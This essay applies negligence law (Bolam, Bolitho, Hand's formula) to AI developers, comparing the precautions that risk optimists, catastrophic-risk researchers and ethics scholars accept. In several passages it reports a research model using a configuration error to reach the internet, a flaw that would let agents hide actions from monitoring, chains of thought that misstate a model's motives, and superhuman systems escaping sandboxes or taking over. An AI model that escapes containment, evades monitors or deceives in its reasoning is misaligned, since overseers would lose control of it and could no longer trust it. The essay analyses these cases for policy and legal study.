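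After arguing with each other for much of 2025, these two teams wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. It grew out of a July workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought in the rest of both teams and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, which the others revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

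All six authors accept that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people want. They expect systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so they recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never relying on alignment as the only defence. They think current systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, tech companies or government decisions.

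They also agree that the leading companies should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe a system is safe. They want independent auditors to examine a model during training as well as at the end, the public to learn of safety incidents quickly, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection.

The two teams disagree about what happens if alignment fails in a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. Larsen and his colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland agree about weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A system much more intelligent than the people overseeing it could presumably find a flaw in its sandbox or persuade someone to let it out. They therefore consider solving alignment extremely important.

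The two teams do disagree about method, but the dispute concerns a kind of system that neither thought anyone had built. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Someone injured by a chatbot or coding agent today would be suing over the kind of system on which the two teams agree.

When rival camps accept the same precaution, a developer who left it out has to find another respectable group to defend the omission. For example, a company that gave an AI system unsupervised control of a data centre couldn't call anyone from either team to testify that this was acceptable practice.

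It is unclear how far this agreement extends. Six people wrote the essay, and people who volunteer for two-day workshops with their opponents are probably easier to reconcile than most. The six did not include LeCun, anyone who wants companies to build faster, as Andreessen does, or any of the AI ethics scholars who reject the whole enterprise, such as Bender. The recommendations are also broad. They do not specify which tests an auditor should run or what result should stop a release, which a judge would want to know. They omit pausing, on which Lifland has since taken a strong position.

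### Eight precautions, camp by camp

Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. On 1 December 2026 he set out more of his team's views in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response to proposals for American legislation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He supports compulsory risk assessments, public disclosure of serious incidents, and outside testing.

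The AI ethics scholars have no equivalent list. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a field that works on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its researchers look for bias in data and models, and ask who should answer for the harm. Some scholars were more specific in March 2023, when Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied to an open letter that had called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. They asked for a rule requiring companies to document and disclose their training data.

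In the table, "silent" means the named source does not mention the precaution, which does not imply approval. "Not found" means we found no evidence of the camp's position, though someone in the camp may well have written on the subject.

| Precaution | Risk optimists | Catastrophic-risk researchers | AI ethics scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Accept a role for government testing, in the Asterisk essay | Accept; Lifland wants outside testing to be compulsory | Not found |
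| Independent audits | Accept, in the Asterisk essay | Accept, in the Asterisk essay | Divided: Raji audits systems, while Bender and Muldowney do not think better checks would make them acceptable |
| Incident reporting | Accept, in the Asterisk essay | Accept; Lifland supports compulsory public disclosure | Not found |
| Bias testing | Silent in the Asterisk essay, though Narayanan and Kapoor elsewhere rank bias above misalignment as a concern | Silent in the Asterisk essay | Accept; Roytburg and Miller describe bias in data and models as a main subject of the field |
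| Dataset documentation | Silent in the Asterisk essay | Silent in the Asterisk essay | Accept, in the 2023 reply by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors |
| Limits on autonomy | Accept for critical systems, in the Asterisk essay | Accept for critical systems, in the Asterisk essay | Not found |
| Closed model weights | Silent in the Asterisk essay; Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay opposes limiting who can obtain capable models | Silent in the Asterisk essay | Not found |
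| Pausing training | Silent in the Asterisk essay; Andreessen opposes slowing down | Divided; Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible | Divided: Roytburg and Miller report broad support for the 2023 moratorium, but Gebru and Bender criticised the letter |

A developer can't rely much on a camp's silence about a safety method. A group that has never discussed bias testing has not accepted leaving it out, so a six-author essay on another subject would give no defence to a company that skipped the testing.

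Two camps may both accept auditing as a precaution but mean different things by it. Raji audits products people already use, while the auditors now admitted by the leading companies mostly check whether anyone could lose control of a model. OpenAI has begun such a scheme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A company that had hired all four would still have little evidence that it had taken care to prevent its model from rejecting a job applicant because of her race.

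These audits have found flaws. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

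Dave Karpf, a longstanding critic of the industry, thinks audits of this sort lack force. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to how regulators oversee banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. A court could accept this argument about enforcement and still treat an audit as a sensible precaution.

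Whether to keep a model's weights closed could become a real dispute over method. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run and change it. A developer who publishes them can't take them back, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry that keeping them closed leaves powerful models in a few hands. Publishing the weights is also something a single company either did or didn't do, unlike many of the recommendations in this debate.

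### Should a careful developer pause?

Pausing divides the camps more clearly than any of the other seven precautions, and 2026 supplied some real cases.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, Reuters reports. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. This was the company's second halt in three months, and it expects to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

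Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident to respond to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for its model weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

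The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median of two to three days in its model, which the team thinks is slightly too low. The effect can be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime.

Other measures would have a much larger effect, by the same group's estimates. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new model for research into more capable ones. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about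 two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, from a model built by people who expect explosive progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute most of its assumptions.

Lifland wants much more than this. His team would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the team would resume the work as slowly as it could without losing.

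Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. But he does want to slow down, which is usually called "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a country or the world. More than 1,000 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for pacing. The policy writer Anton Leicht agrees that a pause followed by a restart from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers pacing, but complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means".

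The ethics scholars are hard to place. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with some recommendations in the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, but they objected to its preoccupation with powerful future minds and thought regulators should deal with what companies were already doing. Roytburg and Miller therefore overstate the agreement a little when they treat support for the moratorium as common ground between ethics and safety researchers.

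In a negligence case, the reason for a pause matters. OpenAI stopped in September because something had broken, much as an airline grounds a plane with a cracked wing. Probably very few experts in any camp would defend continuing to train a model despite a known hole in the sandbox. LeCun would be an odd witness for that defence, given what he has said about OpenAI's sandboxes. A claimant who was hurt because a developer kept training despite such a flaw would have a strong argument, and wouldn't need to persuade the judge that AI might take over the world.

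Lifland's pause is meant to gain time, and one company can't do that alone. If OpenAI had stopped for a year while everyone else carried on, the world would have gained much less than a year. A pause would also risk America's lead over China, and judges normally leave decisions about that to governments. In Bolam, by contrast, the psychiatrists disagreed only about how to treat the patient.

The two-to-three-day estimate could help a defendant. Suppose a claimant called a rival company careless for not making the same delay. The rival could answer that, by the calculations of people who favour pausing, the delay would have made almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The claimant's best reply would be that Anthropic wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment. If a thief stole the rival's badly guarded model and used it to hurt someone, the question would be whether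 six more weeks of security work would have stopped the thief.

The industry has not settled on a custom for pausing either. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Expert testimony on what careful developers do about pausing would have needed revision several times that year.

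### Disputes among catastrophic-risk researchers

People who fear the same catastrophe also disagree about stopping AI development. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, says she often meets the view that the sophisticated position is to worry a lot about over-regulating AI. Others fear that if development stopped, it might not restart for a very long time. Grace thinks both worries are misplaced because the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

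They also disagree about how to decide when a company should stop. One proposal relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

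In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) criticises a version of this approach in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. He objects that deployment is only one source of danger, since thieves could steal a company's research and misuse it even if the company released nothing. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

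Westover's other main objection is more damaging. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

His colleagues at the AI Futures Project would limit computing power instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from research into more capable models to safety research and serving customers. In one illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 per cent to 19. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 per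 cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capabilities once AI automates AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A court could follow this argument fairly easily, because both sides recommend a procedure for preventing the same disaster and one gives reasons why the other's won't work. A barrister could also use Westover's point about theory in a Bolitho check, since a safety case that nobody knows how to make convincing may not have much of a logical basis. OpenAI could answer that written arguments, even imperfect ones, catch mistakes that a company would otherwise miss. The compute cap is only a proposal, so a developer sued over an accident in 2026 could hardly have been following it.

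Amodei writes that AI companies should answer for the harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from liability. He is asking for the ordinary standard of negligence, not the kind of protection that Bolam gives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this passage with approval, but doubts that careful operation can make superintelligence safe and calls Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". So two people who both take the danger seriously could disagree about whether the most careful company in the industry was careful enough.

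The closest parallel to the medical cases is a dispute about reading a model's reasoning. Many current models write out steps (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. OpenAI monitors this text for signs of what a model is trying to do. But research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, has found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

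Under OpenAI's monitoring procedure, the tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. An expert could tell a court whether that rule is reasonable and whether OpenAI followed it. The second question might be harder for OpenAI, given what METR and Redwood found.

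Interpretability, the attempt to understand what a model is doing by examining its internal workings, raises a similar problem. Amodei says that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. The Asterisk essay, written jointly by six people, supports more investment in interpretability and in research on monitoring chains of thought. But wanting to fund research on a technique does not mean accepting it as a safeguard. A cancer specialist can support trials of a new drug and still think a colleague negligent for giving patients only that drug.

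Suppose an agent plans something harmful without writing the plan down, the monitor misses it, and a victim sues. The developer calls a safety researcher who thinks that reading the chain of thought was a reasonable precaution. The victim calls another who had warned that it was unreliable. If Bolam applied to developers at all, this disagreement would be about as close as they would come to the case of the two schools of psychiatrists, yet both witnesses might well be catastrophic-risk researchers.

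## What does the law do when experts disagree about the size of a risk?

Two experts can agree about how to test and isolate a model and still disagree a hundredfold about how likely it is to do serious harm. Much of the public argument about AI is a magnitude dispute of this kind. Courts in England and Pennsylvania tend to treat a dispute about how dangerous something was as a question of fact. The judge or jury decides which side is right, so a defendant can't win merely by showing that respectable people shared its view. But estimates of danger usually come up in court in connection with a precaution that somebody did or didn't take, and the schools-of-thought rules do protect choices between precautions.

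### How far apart the estimates are

The most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI catastrophe is now more than three years old. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Of the 22 participants, eleven were sceptics, made up of two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The other eleven were specialists who worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

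The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of even that small change came from persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

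The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, would find AI systems that could operate on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their minds.

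Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

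The groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question, the probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. So a good part of the dispute is about timing and which outcomes count.

The institute released these results in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. A lawyer could use the article to answer a charge of ignorance, because people who can restate their opponents' case have thought about the risk, which is one thing English judges look for in the Bolitho check. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the project's medians don't show what experts in general believe.

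*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from 272 experts, who were asked in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent on average, if companies and governments carried on as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than the one behind the worried group's 20 per cent, because financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count. With what Saeri and colleagues call pragmatic mitigations, the figure stayed above 10 per cent, so the panel estimated that those measures would remove at most slightly more than half of the risk.

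These numbers are hard to take at face value. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The risks aren't independent, since an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon would count under more than one heading, but if they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and any barrister would raise that in cross-examination.

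Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 about the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The researchers' median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest. The audience, who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, averaged 50.5 per cent before it began.

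Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The lower forecast wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since events with a 30 per cent chance often happen. But a developer who still relied on slow progress after the proof would find that harder to justify.

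### Pennsylvania: the treatment and the wound

In May 1936 an eight-year-old boy fell on a stick, which went five inches into his thigh. Dr Bigelow swabbed the wound with alcohol and iodine and put in a loose gauze drain, but he did not cut it open or inject tetanus antitoxin. Within a week the boy had tetanus. At the trial, five doctors testified that the proper treatment for a puncture wound was to cut it open to its full depth, drain it and give antitoxin. The nine doctors who testified for Dr Bigelow did not dispute that, but said this was not a puncture wound because its wide opening let in air, which tetanus bacteria cannot survive. One called it a "tunneling wound" and another compared it to a blister.

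In *Hodgson v. Bigelow* (1939), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a trial court's order for a new trial after a jury had found for Dr Bigelow. Both sides agreed on how to treat a puncture wound, so there were no rival schools to protect. They disagreed about whether the boy had one. Dr Bigelow had called the injury a "large puncture wound", which weakened his defence. Nine reputable doctors said it wasn't a puncture wound, but that was still a question of fact for the jury.

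Three justices dissented. Justice Schaffer thought doctors, not laymen, should decide what kind of wound it was, and saw no difference between this and any other disagreement about a patient's condition. He had a point, because diagnosing a patient takes at least as much expertise as choosing the treatment, and jurors aren't obviously better at it. The majority's rule makes more sense as a limit on the defence. If doctors could always avoid liability by finding colleagues who saw the patient's condition differently, an agreed treatment would protect very few patients.

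Pennsylvania's intermediate appeal court, the Superior Court, applied the rule to two deaths in the 1980s. Morton Morganstein went to his family doctor with pain in his left armpit and arm. The doctor read his electrocardiogram as normal, prescribed nitroglycerine and told him to rest. Within a week Morganstein died of a heart attack. The family's expert, a cardiologist, said the electrocardiogram suggested unstable angina, which requires immediate admission to hospital. The doctor's expert, also a cardiologist, saw no sign of it, but he didn't deny that a patient with unstable angina belongs in hospital.

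The Superior Court of Pennsylvania, in *Morganstein v. House* (1988), ordered a new trial because the judge should not have instructed the jury on two schools of thought at all. The jurors could have taken the instruction to mean that one supporting expert was enough to clear the doctor. The state's highest court agreed to hear an appeal but dismissed it without deciding the point (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, *Morganstein v. House*, 1990).

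The other case, *D'Angelis v. Zakuto* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 1989), concerned a two-year-old who died after weeks of coughing and bouts of fever. The autopsy revealed pneumonia. His doctor had seen him twice without ordering a chest X-ray, and the defence's experts said the boy had not seemed ill enough to need one. The court held that the jury had to decide whether the doctor should have recognised pneumonia, or at least ordered tests, and that the unexplained instruction on two schools was an error. Judge Kelly agreed that there should be a new trial, but because the instruction had left out the requirement that a school have a considerable number of supporters. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a 1993 note on the doctrine, attributes the majority's decision to the experts' disagreement being about the diagnosis, not the treatment.

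An AI case could easily follow the same pattern. Suppose every expert agrees that a developer must isolate a model that can copy itself onto outside computers. One developer's advisers wrongly think its model can't copy itself, so the developer doesn't isolate it. Under *Hodgson*, the advisers' opinion would be evidence that the developer was careful, but the jury could reject it.

The developer would do better to argue that the signs were obscure. The court in *Hodgson* accepted that a mistaken diagnosis is not negligent when the symptoms are obscure, and distinguished an earlier case, *Duckworth v. Bennett* (1935), on that ground. Risk optimists could say that the supposed signs of a coming AI catastrophe are at least as obscure as those of the hip injury that the surgeon in *Duckworth* failed to identify. But that surgeon had carried out every test that the patient's own expert thought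 proper, so his case would help a developer who ran the accepted tests and found nothing, but not one who skipped them because the danger seemed remote.

### When an estimate becomes a practice

Later in the same year as *Jones v. Chidester*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *Levine v. Rosen* (1992), in which a single trial involved both a missed diagnosis and a dispute over method. Fay Levine had been Dr Rosen's patient for about nineteen years. She testified that she told him in July 1980 and October 1981 that her right nipple had become discoloured and inverted, and that each time he said she was fine and ordered no tests. In December 1981 she arranged a mammogram herself. It showed a mass, which a biopsy confirmed was cancer, and she had a mastectomy and about a year of chemotherapy. Dr Rosen testified that she had never mentioned the nipple, and his records contained no such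 complaint.

The Levines accused Dr Rosen of failing to recognise the symptoms. Nobody disputed that a suddenly inverted and discoloured nipple calls for further tests, so he could not defend himself by relying on a school of thought. The jury had to decide whether Mrs Levine had told him about these changes.

The Levines also said that Dr Rosen should have ordered a mammogram every year once she turned fifty, as the American Cancer Society recommended. His expert replied that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called only for "regular" mammograms, which he took to mean at the doctor's discretion. Justice Zappala, who wrote the opinion, had no doubt that a considerable number of respected doctors supported each view. Dr Rosen could therefore use the two-schools doctrine against the complaint about yearly mammograms, but not the one about missed symptoms. The trial judge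 had not told the jury which complaint the doctrine applied to. He had also told them, wrongly, that Dr Rosen would have to report the result to a licensing board, and the court ordered a new trial.

The court did not discuss why the two organisations disagreed, but they probably weighed the risk differently. Someone who recommends a test every year presumably thinks that a dangerous cancer is quite likely to appear between less frequent tests, while someone who leaves the timing to the doctor is less convinced. If so, a disagreement about the size of a risk had become two published recommendations, each supported by many doctors, and the law protected doctors who followed either one. The doctrine may therefore cover a dispute about the size of a risk once it has led to established rival practices. This is an inference from one case, and the judges had no reason to consider the question in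 those terms.

AI developers have few practices as settled as that. One professional body might tell them to test for hacking ability after every substantial round of training, while another, which thought sudden jumps in ability were rare, might tell them to test "regularly". A developer who tested twice a year could then rely on the looser recommendation without proving that sudden jumps are rare. Without that recommendation, it would have only its own estimate, which a jury could reject. Risk optimists who want to protect developers from lawsuits would probably do better to write testing standards than to argue about probabilities. They would have to write those standards before the accident. Justice Zappala noted that the standard in the Levines' case was that of 1981.

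### England: experts who "cannot both be right"

English judges draw a similar line, with more discomfort. In the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women had developed cervical cancer after screeners reported their smear tests as negative. Five distinguished pathologists disagreed about what some of the slides showed, and about whether a competent screener could have passed them. Lord Woolf held that the Bolam test "has no application" to findings of fact, even when experts disagree about the facts. He divided the case into three questions:

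- What was on the slides?
- Could a careful screener have failed to see it?
- Could a competent screener who knew what was there have treated the slide as negative?

The judge has to decide for himself what was on the slides. Whether the screener was careless depends on what a screener should have known and done at the time, and the court applied Bolam and Bolitho to that question. The women still won, because the trial judge found the defence experts' reasoning illogical. Those experts accepted that a screener should pass a slide only with "absolute confidence" that it was normal, yet they excused screeners who had passed doubtful ones.

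Lord Woolf illustrated his point about facts with *Loveday v Renton*, a whooping cough vaccine case that is probably closer to the AI debate than any of the cancer cases. Doctors were deeply divided on whether the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage in young children. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith said that a respectable body of opinion on one side did not settle the question, even if most doctors shared it. He had to test the experts' reasoning, and he found that the claimant had not proved her case. A judge deciding whether a certain model could have helped someone make a pathogen would presumably test the experts' reasoning in the same way.

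Unlike a cell on a slide, the size of a risk can't be examined again after an accident. The accident is some evidence of how large the risk was. If one expert had put its chance at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, it was a hundred times more likely to happen if the higher estimate was right. But a court mustn't reason in that way when it judges the defendant's care. The trial judge in *Penney* said he had to put out of his mind that all three women later developed cancer. He had to consider what a competent screener would have made of the slides at the time. In an AI case, the court would have to consider what a careful developer should have believed about the danger beforehand, and responsible experts may well differ on that.

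The trial judge in *Penney* had doubted whether Bolam applied, because everyone agreed that the screeners' reports were wrong and nobody was defending them as an acceptable practice. The Court of Appeal never properly dealt with this, because the barristers on both sides had accepted the Bolam test. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), Mr Justice Kerr wished that it had. A hospital pathologist in that case had diagnosed an ulcer from tissue taken from a wound on a man's foot, although the slides contained signs of a malignant melanoma. The hospital argued that its expert's support was enough to clear her, according to the barristers' chambers 12KBW (2017).

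Kerr thought this was the wrong approach to what he called "pure diagnosis", where the doctor only has to say what a slide or scan shows. He reasoned that experts who disagree about treatment can both in a sense be right, because each may speak for a respectable body of opinion. Experts who disagree about whether a misreading was negligent "cannot both be right", and he thought the judge should choose between them. But *Penney* bound him, so "with some regret" he asked only whether the hospital expert's opinion was indefensible, and decided that it was. The decision helped the patient little, because the cancer had probably spread before the pathologist made her mistake.

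Few cases raise only a question of fact. In the High Court's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), radiologists thought a mass in Leia Brady's abdomen was probably an omental infarction (dead fatty tissue). She had an infection, which later caused an abscess that needed surgery. The deputy judge, Andrew Lewis QC, treated what the scans showed as a question of fact and found that they showed the infection. But her lawyers' main complaint was that nobody had taken a biopsy. Whether to investigate further is a choice about what to do, so he applied the Bolam test to that complaint in the ordinary way.

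She lost. The judge found that the radiologists had been wrong but not negligent, and that the surgeon had acted reasonably in getting a second opinion from another hospital (*Quarterly Medical Law Review*, 2020). *Falling outside the principles of pure diagnosis cases* (2020), a blog post on the judgment, suggests that she would probably have won if it had been a pure diagnosis case.

Claims against AI developers would usually look more like Brady's case than Muller's. The claimant will say that the developer should have run another test, delayed the release or built a stronger sandbox, and rarely only that it misread a test result. If English developers can use Bolam at all, they will want to present each mistake about danger as a reasonable decision not to investigate further.

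### What a precaution is worth

Judge Learned Hand, who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, later set out how the size of a risk affects the care that the law requires. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour while nobody was on board to look after it. Hand said that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L). It is negligent to leave out the precaution if

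B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces the risk, it has to cost less than the part of the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a precaution would halve the chance of it. A catastrophic-risk researcher puts that chance at 1 per cent, so the expected loss is $10 million and the precaution is worth $5 million. A risk optimist puts the chance at 0.01 per cent, which makes the expected loss $100,000 and the precaution worth $50,000. Both would say a careful developer must take the precaution if it costs $20,000, and neither would if it costs $20 million. They disagree only when it costs between $50,000 and $5 million.

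The formula and the schools-of-thought rules can lead to different results inside that range. Suppose the developer left out a precaution that costs $1 million. Under the formula, the jury must choose a probability. If it chooses about 0.1 per cent, the precaution was worth $500,000 and the developer was not negligent. If it accepts the researcher's higher estimate, the developer was negligent. Under Bolam, the developer would win in either case, so long as a responsible body of experts accepted leaving the precaution out.

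Real trials are much less tidy than the formula, and few jurors see it. But judges make the same comparison in words, as the Court of Appeal did in *Penney*. If a screener wrongly passed a slide, a woman could die, whereas wrongly referring one would at worst cause some anxiety and a repeat test, which Lord Woolf called "a small price to pay".

The Supreme Court of Washington went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding an ophthalmologist negligent for not testing a patient's eye pressure for glaucoma, even though the profession's standard did not require the test. Only about one in 25,000 people under forty has the disease, but the test was cheap and harmless. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* cites the case as an exception to the usual rule, and other courts have mostly declined to follow it.

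For the worst harms, the gap between the camps' estimates may matter less than it seems. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should get the same policy response, since both are "too damn high". Even the median sceptic's 0.12 per cent, in a world of about eight billion people, means nearly ten million expected deaths. A precaution that reliably removed a tenth of that risk would be worth an enormous sum on either group's figures. It is harder to tell whether a given precaution would remove any of it. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that one company's measures may do very little. The formula also assumes that everyone measures the loss in the same way, but how to measure it is a value judgement.

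Negligence claims over AI will come from accidents much smaller than human extinction, and courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless in the first place. If an AI agent stole a company's customer data, the company could not win just by proving that the developer had risked human extinction. It would need estimates of how likely agents are to steal data, but forecasters have mostly studied much larger harms.

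### Foreseeability comes first

A court must find that a reasonable developer could have foreseen this kind of harm before it weighs any precaution. If the harm was not foreseeable, the developer may owe no duty, or the loss may be too remote. A catastrophic-risk researcher will testify that the danger was obvious, while an optimist may call it "speculative", as Narayanan and Kapoor do with catastrophic misalignment. If the judge agrees with the optimist, the claim can fail before the court considers what the developer should have done.

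The answer can change from one trial to the next, even when the facts are the same. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. The oil caught fire and damaged a wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owners sued and eventually lost, because the trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The owners could hardly argue otherwise, since their own welders had probably ignited it. The owners of the damaged ships then sued over the same fire, with different evidence, and won. The Privy Council held that a competent ship's engineer would have known there was a small but real risk, and had no good reason to ignore it when the leak was so easy to stop.

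A foreseeable risk can still be too small to require action. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. The club knew that balls could leave the ground, since about six had done so in thirty years. The House of Lords held that the chance of hurting someone was so slight that a reasonable club could carry on playing.

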